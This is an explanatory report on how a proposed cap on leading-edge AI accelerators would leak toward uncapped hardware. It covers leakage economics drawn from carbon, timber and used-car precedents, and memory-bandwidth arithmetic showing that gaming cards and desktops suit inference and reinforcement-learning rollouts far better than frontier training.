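# Substitution toward uncapped hardware when leading-edge AI accelerators become scarce

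## What a cap on AI chips covers and what it leaves out

A production cap on AI chips is a proposed limit on how many of the most powerful AI processors the world's factories may make in a year. Supporters want to slow the growth of AI systems by slowing the growth of the hardware they run on. No such cap is in force anywhere. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) provides one detailed draft, a treaty text with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit in California. If governments adopted a cap, the capped chips would become scarce and expensive, and some buyers would make do with hardware outside the limit, such as older chips, gaming cards, desktop computers with unusually large memories, and chips from less advanced factories. Much of a cap's effect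 would depend on how much AI work that hardware can do.

### The hardware and its measures

An AI accelerator is a processor specialized for multiplying large grids of numbers on a very large scale. Running a language model consists mostly of such multiplications. The usual reference chip is the H100, which the American company Nvidia released in 2022.

An accelerator does its arithmetic on the logic die, a piece of silicon about the size of a postage stamp. The die sits idle whenever memory cannot supply data fast enough. Makers of accelerators therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside the die and connected to it by thousands of short links. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM and can read about 3.3 trillion bytes from it per second. The RTX 4090, Nvidia's top gaming card of the same year, has 24 gigabytes of ordinary graphics memory and can read about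 1 trillion bytes per second.

Many models do not fit on one chip. A model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned, takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Its operator has to split it across at least two H100s, which must keep exchanging intermediate results over wiring called the interconnect.

Developers use this hardware for training and inference. In training, they run huge quantities of text or other data through a model and adjust its parameters slightly after each batch. In inference, people use the finished model, and its parameters stay fixed. Training a large model ties thousands of chips together for weeks on a single job, while inference consists of many small, largely independent jobs.

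Engineers measure computing work in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and chip speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). An H100 peaks at about 990 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, which stores each number in 16 binary digits. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A single H100 running at its peak would need 96 years to do that much work. Ten thousand H100s would need about nine days at 40% utilization, a more realistic figure for the share of peak speed that a chip reaches on real work.

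A treaty or regulation can specify computing speed using either of two further measures. Scher and colleagues count capacity in H100-equivalents, each worth 990 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. Nvidia's older A100, at 312 trillion, counts as a little under a third of an H100. US export controls use total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers. Each multiply-and-add step counts as two operations, so an H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision and its TPP is 990 × 16 = 15,840. Its TPP is the same at 8-bit precision because the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long.

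Neither measure includes memory. Scher and colleagues accept this because they think operations per second matter more overall. The simplification fits substitutes poorly, because gaming cards can perform many operations per second but have little memory, while some desktop computers have plenty of memory but perform fewer operations per second.

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing. Nodes are named in nanometres, and although the names no longer match the size of any part of the chip, a smaller number still means denser and more efficient circuits. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, makes most AI chips on versions of its five-nanometre node. To print circuits that fine, it uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines. The older technique uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light at 193 nanometres. Export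 controls leave Chinese factories with only DUV machines. SMIC, the largest Chinese chipmaker, still reaches seven nanometres with them by exposing the same layer of a chip several times, and it makes the Ascend accelerators of the Chinese company Huawei this way.

### What a cap would be

Hardware appeals to would-be regulators because it is tangible and few companies can make it, as Sastry and Heim (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Unlike software, which can be copied for free, an H100 has to be made in a particular plant. According to Scher and colleagues, TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips for AI, two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and perhaps two or three plants run the five-nanometre node. They add that China has an emerging supply chain of its own.

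The draft agreement aims to prevent superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. It relies mainly on banning training runs above a set number of FLOP, requiring owners to place all but small groups of AI chips in monitored sites, and restricting research. As a backstop, the seventh paragraph of Article VI lets an Executive Council limit the total number of AI chips made each year. This limit is meant to guard against "breakout", in which a country builds up a large capacity to make chips, leaves the agreement, and races to superintelligence before anyone can stop it.

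The paragraph contains no number. It specifies only that a limit should leave room to replace ageing chips and to expand modestly for approved uses, which implies a limit well above zero. The Council would at first consist of the United States and China and would decide by consensus, so either government could block a cap or any later tightening of it. The commentary also mentions a harsher alternative, a ban on all new AI chips, if inspectors cannot keep track of production.

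A production cap lowers the total number of AI chips made, so every buyer faces the shortage, including buyers in the countries that imposed it. Existing US export controls instead restrict who may buy a chip. If Nvidia loses a customer in China, it can sell the same chip in Texas, so world output need not fall.

### The political position in late 2026

Much support for slowing AI down appeared in 2026, but little of it called for a limit on chips. In July the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a long scenario that the group recommends but says plainly it does not expect to happen. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, which would let them cap it, and track down existing chips. The planners think 98.5% of these could be found, according to Astral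 Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a summary by a blogger who contributed some of the plan's text.

Later that month, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one ever becomes necessary, but didn't specify which tools (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Some of the Plan A team followed up with ideas for American regulation that focused on what companies do with the chips they have. One option in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues 2026) would require companies to use, for example, 70% of their computing capacity to serve outside customers.

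Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed. A day later, in September, US President Donald Trump rejected the idea, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" and that he wanted to keep the American lead over China, according to ABC13 Houston's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Hsiao (2026) noted in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that even Amodei conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might be out of reach. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. By December the dispute in Washington was about export controls, and Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes the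 choice as bargaining with China over them or enforcing them strictly.

### The hardware outside the limit

A cap on leading-edge accelerators would leave at least five kinds of hardware uncapped.

| Hardware | Example | Who makes it | Existing stock or new production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older data-centre accelerators | Nvidia A100 | Nvidia, AMD, Google | Existing stock |
| Gaming graphics cards | Nvidia RTX 4090 and 5090 | Nvidia, AMD, Intel | Both |
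| Memory-modified cards | RTX 4090 rebuilt with 48 gigabytes | Independent workshops, mostly in China | Existing cards, rebuilt |
| Desktop computers with unified memory (one pool that the main and graphics processors share) | Apple Mac Studio | Apple, AMD, Nvidia | Mostly new production |
| Accelerators from older process nodes | Huawei Ascend | Huawei, with SMIC | Mostly new production |

Chips of the capped type also belong in the first row if they left the factory before the cap began. A limit on new production doesn't stop an H100 from 2024 from working. The draft by Scher and colleagues would put most such chips under inspection but wouldn't reduce their number.

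Whether a cap covers the other rows depends on how it is drafted. Some drafts would cover the last row entirely. Scher and colleagues, for example, set the threshold for "advanced" chips at 28 nanometres, a much older process than anything Huawei uses. China has its own reasons to expand production of these chips. James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, described a plan for a national network of data centres running on 80% Chinese-made chips, and doubted that local factories could supply enough of them by 2028.

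It is less clear whether the cap covers gaming cards and desktop computers. TSMC makes the processors for most of them, so inspectors would know which factories to visit, but millions of people buy these machines for other purposes. The draft lets countries inside the agreement trade advanced chips freely among themselves if the chips do not count as AI chips. Its definition of AI chips leaves room for repurposed hardware but does not specify which hardware. According to the commentary, inspectors would recognise an AI chip by its large HBM capacity and its circuits for multiplying grids of numbers. Current gaming cards have these circuits but no HBM.

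### Uncovered capacity and leakage

People who worry about substitutes may mean either uncovered capacity or leakage. Uncovered capacity is all AI computing capacity outside the cap, for whatever reason. Leakage is the part of it that goes into AI work only because the cap has made capped chips scarce. The leakage rate is leakage divided by the capped capacity that the limit removed.

Leakage and uncovered capacity can differ widely. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, for the research group Epoch AI. At that rate, 100 units of capacity would become 330 in a year. If a cap stopped all new production of these chips and none wore out, the total would stay at 100, so the cap would remove 230 units. Assume that gaming cards and desktops were already doing 12 units' worth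 of AI work and that high prices draw in another 23 (both numbers are invented). Leakage would be 23 units, or 10% of the capacity removed, and most regulators would call that leakage rate a success. Uncovered capacity would be 135 units, made up of the 100 that existed when the cap began, the 12 and the 23.

The same hardware can count as leakage in one case and not in another. When one AI company sells its A100s to another, the world's capacity does not change, so there is no leakage. If the seller would otherwise have scrapped them, their extra years of service do count as leakage. Ascend chips that Huawei would have made anyway, because its customers cannot buy enough from Nvidia, are uncovered capacity but not leakage. A production line that Huawei adds because a cap has raised prices is leakage.

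Which quantity matters depends on what the cap is for. A government that wants to slow the overall growth of AI computing should look at the leakage rate, the share of the intended reduction that is lost, but one that fears someone will secretly train a dangerous model has to look at the absolute amount of hardware available for that training. Scher and colleagues take the second view in explaining why their agreement would search for old chips even though new ones quickly outnumber them. They argue that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, not just their share of the total. By that standard, a large existing stock is a concern even if the leakage rate is low.

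Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would require linking 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. This computing capacity exists with or without a cap on accelerators. It would become leakage only if a cap drove someone to try linking the devices, which nobody could do in secret at that scale. The plan therefore leaves consumer devices alone. It would consider tradable production quotas, or a redesign that makes the chips useless for training, only if production were heading for about twice today's level.

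Sales records, customs data and inspections can in principle establish how much hardware lies outside a cap. But estimating leakage requires knowing what buyers would have done at the old prices, because leakage is measured against a world without the cap.

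## Economic theory: when buyers switch and how much leaks

Economic theory can identify the facts an estimate of leakage would need. The starting point is a single buyer choosing between two chips.

### The switching rule

A buyer who wants computing done cheaply compares chips by cost per unit of work, which is hourly cost divided by useful output per hour. The buyer switches to a weaker, uncapped chip when it costs less per unit of work than the capped one. Suppose an uncapped chip costs $1 an hour and does a quarter of a capped chip's work. Four of them replace one capped chip for $4 an hour, so switching saves money once the capped chip costs more than that. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* gives a price of $2.35 an hour for a one-year H100 rental in March 2026. At that price, the weaker chip would have to cost less than about 59 cents an hour.

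*Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) divides hourly cost into depreciation, electricity and maintenance. A cap raises the purchase price of capped chips, and therefore their depreciation, but not their electricity bill. Several weak chips usually draw more power than the strong chip they replace, so switching is more attractive where electricity is cheap. People who own old chips have already paid for them, so they will keep a chip running as long as its work earns more than its electricity and maintenance cost, unless somebody offers to buy it for more than they would make by keeping it.

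Useful output is harder to measure because it depends on the job and the size of the operation. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) compares two ways of running the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 on H100s that cost about $2.60 an hour each. A machine with eight H100s can serve about sixteen users at once at a comfortable speed, and a million tokens (words or pieces of words) cost about $21. A cluster of 96 H100s serves so many users at once that its chips are rarely idle, and a million tokens cost 26 cents.

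If a desktop computer could produce the same output for $5, a hospital with one eight-chip machine should switch to it today, even without a cap. A cloud company with a busy cluster should not switch until its H100s cost about nineteen times as much. A cap would therefore lead small operators to switch long before the largest ones, though some of the small ones would have switched anyway.

### A formula for leakage

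When many buyers switch, they bid up the price of the substitutes. The higher price brings out more supply, but it also makes some buyers give up. Murray, McCarl and Lee (2004), in *Estimating Leakage from Forest Carbon Sequestration Programs*, worked out the result for forests, where protecting one area from logging sends timber buyers to another. If both kinds of hardware are counted by useful output, their formula for the leakage rate *L* becomes:

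*L* = γ*e* / (*e* + *E*(1 + γφ))

- *e* is the elasticity of uncapped supply, the percentage by which suppliers increase the uncapped hardware in AI use when its price rises by 1%.
- *E* is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which buyers cut their use of AI computing when its price rises by 1%.
- γ is the quality discount, which runs from 0 for hardware that cannot replace a capped chip at all to 1 for a perfect replacement. At 0.5, half of the demand for the missing chips turns to substitutes at the old prices.
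- φ is the capacity the cap removes, divided by the uncapped capacity already in AI use.

In the previous section's invented example, a cap removed 230 units of capacity and left 112 units uncapped, so φ was about 2. The table keeps φ at that value and varies the other parameters.

| Case | Demand elasticity *E* | Supply elasticity *e* | Quality discount γ | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3% |
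| Middle | 0.7 | 1 | 0.5 | 21% |
| High | 0.2 | 2 | 0.9 | 70% |

The values for *e* and γ are illustrative, while those for *E* reflect a disagreement between papers. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) assumes an elasticity between 0.2 and 0.7, on the grounds that computing is a small part of what AI services are worth to their users. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) expects a figure above 1 for inference, because cheaper computing makes new uses worthwhile. Neither paper measured the elasticity. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimated elasticities just above 1 from daily prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. But they measured demand for one model from one provider, and in tokens rather than chips. Customers can often get the same model from another provider if the price rises, so demand in the market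 as a whole probably responds less.

The low estimate of leakage depends most on supply. Starting from the middle case, cutting *e* to 0.2 lowers the leakage rate from 21% to 6%, while raising *E* to 1.2 or cutting γ to 0.3 only lowers it to about 15%. The formula is also an approximation that works best for small changes, and a drastic cap would cause a large one. If the elasticities stayed constant however far prices rose, leakage would be about 25% in the middle case and 77% in the high one.

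Murray and colleagues checked their formula against restrictions on logging in the national forests of the US Pacific Northwest in the 1990s. An earlier statistical model of the lumber market estimated that the restrictions cut federal harvests by about 2.1 billion board feet a year, and that private owners in the West replaced 43% of this. Extra logging in the US South and Canada brought the estimated total replaced to 84%. The formula gives 87%, but it used elasticities from the same model, so the match is weaker evidence than an independent check would be.

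Leakage was so high because lumber buyers hardly respond to price (*E* was only 0.06) and because the protected timber was a small part of the market. As Murray and colleagues point out, a small restriction leaks proportionally more than a large one. A narrow cap on AI chips that covered only the best accelerator would also leak heavily, for two reasons. It would remove little capacity compared with what remained, so φ would be small, and the next-best accelerator would be a close substitute, so γ would be high.

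### Old chips, new chips and shared supplies

Supply elasticity depends on how long suppliers have had to respond. Supply from existing stock can increase within weeks. For example, a company can rent out idle A100s, or a gamer can sell a card to someone who will run a language model on it. But this stock is finite, because higher prices cannot increase the number of chips made in past years.

Car markets provide an example of this substitution. Fuel-economy standards apply to new cars and make them more expensive. This raises the value of used cars, so owners repair vehicles they would otherwise have scrapped. Jacobsen and van Benthem (2015), in *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*, estimated that a 1% rise in a used car's value lowers the scrapping rate by about 0.7%. In their model of the American car fleet, 13–16% of the expected fuel savings leaked away because older cars stayed in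 use longer.

Suppose chip owners behaved the same way and normally scrapped 10% of their older accelerators each year. If the value of those accelerators doubled, the scrapping rate would fall to about 6%, which would keep an extra 4% of the old stock in use that year. Even if owners scrapped nothing, the gain would be only 10%.

New production has no such ceiling, but it takes years to respond fully. Chipmakers can switch existing production lines between products fairly quickly, but a new plant has to be built, equipped and tuned for a long time before most of its chips work. A cap that seems effective in its first year could therefore leak much more by its fifth.

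Capped accelerators and gaming cards also compete for some of the same supplies, which could speed up this response. TSMC makes both the H100 and the RTX 4090 on versions of its five-nanometre node, so it could use capacity for wafers, the silicon discs on which it makes chips, to supply gaming cards when H100s no longer need it. The two products use different memory, but the same few companies make HBM and graphics memory and can shift some production between them. The overlap is smallest in packaging, the step that joins chips into a finished product. Accelerators need a specialized kind to mount HBM beside the logic die and gaming cards don't, so spare packaging lines would mainly help makers of other accelerators with HBM.

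A cap would thus make some wafers and memory cheaper, which would make the uncapped hardware that uses them cheaper to build. The leakage formula leaves this out because it takes the cost of making substitutes as given. Climate economists call a similar effect the energy channel. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, a review by Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), explains that if one region taxes carbon and burns less coal, the world price of coal falls and other regions burn more.

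Physical limits would contain the effect for chips. Suppose a wafer of gaming chips provides a quarter of the useful AI computing that the same wafer would have provided as accelerators. Even if the factory turned every freed wafer into gaming chips, those chips would replace only 25% of the lost capacity. The true figure would be lower because gamers would buy many of the cards.

### Evidence from carbon pricing

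Most research on leakage comes from climate policy, where a government makes some factories pay for their emissions and exempt rivals take over part of their business. Fowlie (2007), in *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage*, modelled industries with a few large firms that know their own output affects the price. Exempt firms replace only part of the output that regulated firms cut, because producing more would push the price back down. If all firms pollute equally and none runs out of capacity, Fowlie's equations imply that one exempt firm makes up half of the lost output and four make up 80%. By this reasoning, a chip cap would cause less leakage than it would in a competitive market, because only a handful of companies make the processors in uncapped hardware.

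Leakage can still be large in such a market. Fowlie simulated a carbon market for California's electricity industry that exempted power plants in other states. Those plants increased their emissions enough to offset 62–65% of the cuts inside California. Total emissions fell by about 3%, compared with 9–10% when the rules covered out-of-state plants too. Electricity is close to the worst case for leakage because power from Nevada works just as well as power from California.

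*Mitigating Emissions Leakage in Incomplete Carbon Markets* (Fowlie and Reguant, 2020) uses past changes in energy prices to estimate "market transfer rates", which measure how exempt production responds to a change in regulated production. It combines these rates with emissions data to simulate a carbon tax on American manufacturing, and finds a median leakage rate of 46%. For chips, the equivalent of the market transfer rate is the leakage rate itself.

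Measured leakage is usually lower than simulated leakage. The modelling studies reviewed by Chen and colleagues gave an average of 27%, with results from −8% to 90%. Studies of schemes already in operation found no clear effect on trade in goods and an uncertain one on electricity trade between American states. The clearest effect was on investment, as firms put new operations outside the regulated area. For cement and steel, *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade*, an OECD working paper, estimates that trade offset around 13% of the domestic emissions cuts from carbon prices. Another OECD paper, *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, covers manufacturing in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020 and puts the median rate at about 3% and the average at 14%. Rates were much higher in small open economies and in sectors such as basic metals.

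The 13% should not be applied to chips. Most carbon prices have been low, and the European Union shielded its most exposed industries from the cost by giving them free emission permits. A chip cap would remove the product itself, and buyers who could not get it at any price would have stronger reasons to look elsewhere. However, steel from an exempt mill can replace steel from a regulated one, while a gaming card can do only some of an H100's jobs. The first difference would make leakage higher for chips than for carbon and the second would make it lower, and the carbon data do not show which effect is larger.

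Chen and colleagues found that modelled leakage falls by about 4.7 percentage points for each additional tenth of world emissions that a scheme covers. This result does seem likely to carry over to chips, because it agrees with the timber formula. A chip cap that included more kinds of hardware should leak less because there would be less hardware outside the cap to expand.

### The cryptocurrency-mining booms

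Demand from outside gaming has caused sudden surges in gaming card sales before. People mine some cryptocurrencies by running large numbers of calculations on their computers in return for new coins. Ethereum, one of the biggest, used a calculation that suited gaming cards. When its price soared in 2017 and in 2020–21, miners bought cards in bulk, shops ran out, and resale prices rose well above list prices.

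Miners followed the switching rule by buying any card that could mine coins worth more than its purchase price and electricity, and they outbid gamers for those cards. But mining suited this hardware unusually well, since each card could work almost alone and needed only a modest amount of memory. The quality discount would be steeper for large AI models, which may have to be split across many chips.

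In 2021 Nvidia tried to keep the two groups of buyers apart with Lite Hash Rate, a limiter that slowed a card when it detected Ethereum mining. Nvidia's stated aim, quoted in PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*, was to get "more GeForce cards at better prices into the hands of gamers". Nvidia accidentally disabled the first version by releasing driver software without the restriction. It then put an improved version on every card in the series except the RTX 3090.

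By August 2021 mining programs could recover about 70% of a limited card's full speed. The mining company NiceHash later restored full speed on all but two limited models, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. By then the limiter had stayed at least partly effective for about a year. Even at 70% speed, a card's hardware cost per unit of mining was 43% higher than at full speed.

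Governments that wanted to exempt gaming cards from a cap might ask makers to fit a similar limiter against AI work. This would be harder than limiting Ethereum mining, which was one specific calculation that Nvidia's software could detect. AI models rely on multiplying grids of numbers, and modern games do the same on the same circuits to sharpen their images.

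## Hardware arithmetic: why weaker chips suit inference better than frontier training

An RTX 4090 gaming card peaks at about 165 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, a sixth of the H100's 990 trillion. But matching one H100 rarely takes six cards, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and the length of the wait depends on the job. Between three and four cards are enough when serving single users of a small model, while in a large training run, adding more cards eventually stops helping.

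### The roofline model

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a job performs for each byte it moves between memory and processor. Williams, Waterman and Patterson used it in 2009 to put a ceiling on a chip's speed, according to ZeroEntropy's *Arithmetic Intensity*. The formula of their roofline model is:

attainable speed = min(peak speed, memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

On a graph, speed rises with intensity until it reaches the chip's peak, then stays flat. A job on the slope is memory-bound, so a faster processor would not speed it up, while a job on the flat part is compute-bound. The two parts meet where intensity equals peak speed divided by memory bandwidth, a ratio that ATPESC (2026), Argonne National Laboratory's supercomputing course, calls the machine balance. It is about 295 operations per byte for an H100 and about 165 for an RTX 4090.

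For a language model, intensity roughly equals the number of tokens the chip processes together. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of an online textbook from Google DeepMind, derives this from the size of the multiplications. Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, and takes up two bytes at 16-bit precision. A chip that processes *B* tokens together reads each parameter once and uses it *B* times, so it does 2*B* operations for every two bytes it reads, or *B* per byte.

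Running a model has two stages. In prefill, the chip processes the user's whole prompt at once, so 2,000 tokens give an intensity above 1,000 and the work is compute-bound. Training is also compute-bound because, as in prefill, the text already exists and the chip can process thousands of tokens together. In decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. With a single user, the intensity is about 1, which limits the H100 to 3.35 trillion FLOP/s, a third of 1% of its peak, and the RTX 4090 to about 1 trillion.

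The gaming card is thus six times slower than the H100 in prefill but only 3.3 times slower in single-user decode, so it is less suited to long prompts with short answers. In an example from How To Scale Your Model's *Serving LLaMA 3-70B on TPUs*, with prompts of 8,192 tokens and answers of 512, an operator needs three times as many machines for prefill as for decode.

### Decode for one user and for many

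Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, uses all of its 8 billion parameters for every token. At 16-bit precision, these parameters take up 16 gigabytes. Each user also needs a key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for the text so far. The chip has to reread this cache for every new token. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) puts its size at 0.54 gigabytes for a text of about 4,000 tokens.

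For one user, the chip reads about 16.5 gigabytes per token. Dividing that by memory bandwidth gives 4.9 milliseconds per token on the H100, or about 200 tokens per second, and 16.5 milliseconds on the RTX 4090, or about 60. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) uses the same calculation as a lower limit on decode time.

An operator can also generate the next token for many users in one pass, which is called batching. The chip then reads the parameters once for everybody but still reads each user's cache separately. The textbook's formula is:

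time per token = users × cache size / bandwidth + max(size of parameters / bandwidth, 2 × users × number of parameters / peak speed)

The number of users a chip can serve depends on how much memory is left after the parameters are loaded. An RTX 4090 has 8 gigabytes left, enough for 14 caches, and an H100 has 64 gigabytes, enough for 119. Both chips take about 24 milliseconds to read their full memory, but in that time the H100 produces 119 tokens and the RTX 4090 produces 14.

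| Llama 3 8B, ceiling in tokens per second | RTX 4090 | H100 | RTX 4090s per H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user, 16-bit parameters | 60 | 200 | 3.3 |
| Memory full, 16-bit parameters | 600 (14 users) | 5,000 (119 users) | 8.3 |
| Memory full, 4-bit parameters | 1,550 (37 users) | 5,700 (141 users) | 3.7 |

Batching favours the H100 so strongly because of its larger memory, not its arithmetic speed. Even with 119 users, the arithmetic would take only 2 of the 24 milliseconds. Compressing the parameters to 4 bits closes much of the gap because it frees 12 gigabytes, half of the gaming card's memory but only 15% of the H100's. Patel and Singh say one common method does this with minimal loss of accuracy.

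These ratios can be used directly in the switching rule. If an H100 rents for $2.35 an hour, an RTX 4090 is cheaper for single users only below 70 cents an hour. With full batches, the limit is 28 cents at 16 bits and 64 cents at 4 bits. The ratios are more reliable than the speeds because, according to *Inference Arithmetic*, real serving systems reach only 20–50% of their theoretical throughput.

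Batching also makes each user wait longer for the next token. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) models this trade-off between cost per token and speed. Overnight jobs can use the largest batches because nobody is waiting for the output.

### Sparse models and large memories

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many blocks of parameters, called experts. Mixtral 8×7B has 46.7 billion parameters but uses 12.9 billion per token. All 46.7 billion must be held in memory, but when serving a single user, the chip reads only the active ones at each step.

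Sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, suit machines with plenty of memory and modest bandwidth. A desktop computer with 128 gigabytes of memory and 270 gigabytes per second of bandwidth could run Mixtral at 8-bit precision at up to 21 tokens per second, ignoring the cache. If every parameter were active, the limit would be 6 tokens per second. An RTX 4090 has almost four times the desktop's bandwidth but could not hold the model at that precision. DeepSeek-V3 is sparser still, with about 37 billion of its roughly 700 billion parameters active, according to *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026).

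The benefit of sparse models shrinks as users are added. Different tokens go to different experts, so in a large batch the chip reads nearly all the parameters at every step. An H100 running Mixtral would need about 1,070 tokens in its batch to become compute-bound, compared with 295 for a model that uses all its parameters for every token. A cloud company can gather that many users and spread the experts over many chips. Sparse models therefore help a hospital with a few desktops much more than they help anyone who wants to compete with a busy cluster.

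A model too large for one gaming card has to be split between several. If the owner splits every layer, the cards have to exchange results at each layer. The RTX 4090 lacks NVLink, Nvidia's fast direct connection between chips, so it communicates over PCIe, the general-purpose connection inside a computer, at 32 gigabytes per second in each direction. *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series* puts the traffic for one prefill pass of Llama 3 70B at about 10 gigabytes, which takes a third of a second at that speed. The owner can instead put whole layers on different cards, which requires much less traffic, but with a single user only one card works at a time.

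### What a frontier training run needs

Inference spreads easily over many machines because the parameters stay fixed. Two copies of a model in different cities can serve different users without exchanging data, and if one is slow, only its users are affected. In training, each step changes the parameters, and the next step needs the updated values. Normally all the chips must combine their results before any can continue, so the slowest chip limits the speed of the whole run.

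Training also takes much more memory than inference. For each parameter, the chips store the parameter, its gradient (the direction to adjust it) and the optimizer state (running averages of past gradients that determine the size of the adjustment). *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, in How To Scale Your Model, counts 10 bytes per parameter for the parameters and optimizer state with Adam, a standard optimizer. A 16-bit gradient adds two more bytes. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs 840 gigabytes before any text goes in, which takes 11 H100s or 35 RTX 4090s to hold.

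Thousands of cards together have more than enough memory for this, but the traffic between them is the obstacle. In the usual method, each chip stores a slice of the model and processes its own share of the text. It collects the other slices as it needs them, once during the forward pass through the layers and once during the backward pass, and then the chips combine their gradients. Each of these three exchanges moves two bytes per parameter, so a model with 70 billion parameters requires 420 gigabytes of traffic per chip at every step.

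Now compare 1,000 H100s with 6,000 RTX 4090s, which have the same total peak speed, training this model on 4 million tokens per step.

| Per step | 1,000 H100s | 6,000 RTX 4090s |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per chip | 4,000 | 667 |
| Arithmetic at peak speed | 1.7 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| Data per chip | 420 gigabytes | 420 gigabytes |
| Link speed (one way) | 400 gigabytes per second | 32 gigabytes per second |
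| Time for the exchange | 1.05 seconds | 13 seconds |

The H100 link speed comes from *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026) and applies between servers. Chips can communicate and calculate at the same time, so a step takes as long as the slower of the two. The H100s finish their exchange before the arithmetic is done, while the gaming cards sit idle for 87% of the step. Doubling the number of cards would halve the arithmetic time, but each card would still have to receive 420 gigabytes, so a step would still last 13 seconds. A larger batch would give the cards more to do during the exchange, but according to the textbook, the returns diminish because the gradients of a very large batch already contain almost no noise.

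Better engineering can cut the traffic. If groups of six or seven cards split each layer's multiplications between them, the exchange takes about two seconds by the textbook's formulas, nearly as fast as the arithmetic. This assumes that every card can exchange data with every other at 32 gigabytes per second, which is far too high, since cards in different computers have to share a network connection. If eight cards share a 100-gigabit connection, which is fast by most standards, each computer receives its 420 gigabytes in 34 seconds. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on about 15 trillion tokens. At 4 million tokens a step, that would take the gaming cards four years and the H100s 74 days at peak speed.

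Sparse models need even more tokens per chip, because each token uses only a few experts but the chips still have to exchange the parameters of all of them. *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* calculates that when a model uses 4 of its 128 experts per token, an H100 needs about 80,000 tokens to stay busy, 32 times as many as for a dense model. Developers avoid this requirement by placing different experts on different chips, which also requires fast links.

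Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimated in 2024 that, even in the best data centres, moving data would begin to hold back training runs above 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, about 3,000 times the compute used to train Llama 3 70B. With slower links, this happens in much smaller runs unless developers synchronize less often, as several experiments have tried.

### Reinforcement learning, where weak chips can help

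The argument so far concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict existing text. Developers then improve the model through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a checker or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Producing these attempts, called rollouts, is inference, and much of it is memory-bound decode.

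Rollouts take up most of the time in reinforcement learning. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of about 70%, 85% and, for long outputs, more than 90% of each step. Its own tests gave 49%, or 58% when the model reasoned at greater length. *RollPacker* (2025) reports 71% for rollouts on one task, with 22% for training and 7% for scoring. *SortedRL* (2026) and *EfficientRollout* (2026) also report about 70% for rollouts.

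These figures are mostly shares of time, and rollouts' share of the arithmetic is much smaller. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the developer trains once on every attempt, rollouts therefore account for a quarter of the operations. They take so long because decode leaves most of an H100's arithmetic capacity idle. Moving them to gaming cards would free expensive chips from work they do inefficiently.

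Rollout machines also depend less on fast links, because they don't exchange gradients. They receive new parameters after an update and send back text. *SortedRL* gives 15–20 minutes as typical for one rollout step of a 32-billion-parameter model. The model's 64 gigabytes of parameters would cross a 10-gigabit connection in under a minute. *ReFlow* (2026) describes a growing practice of running rollouts and training in parallel on separate hardware, with the trainer accepting attempts from slightly older versions of the model.

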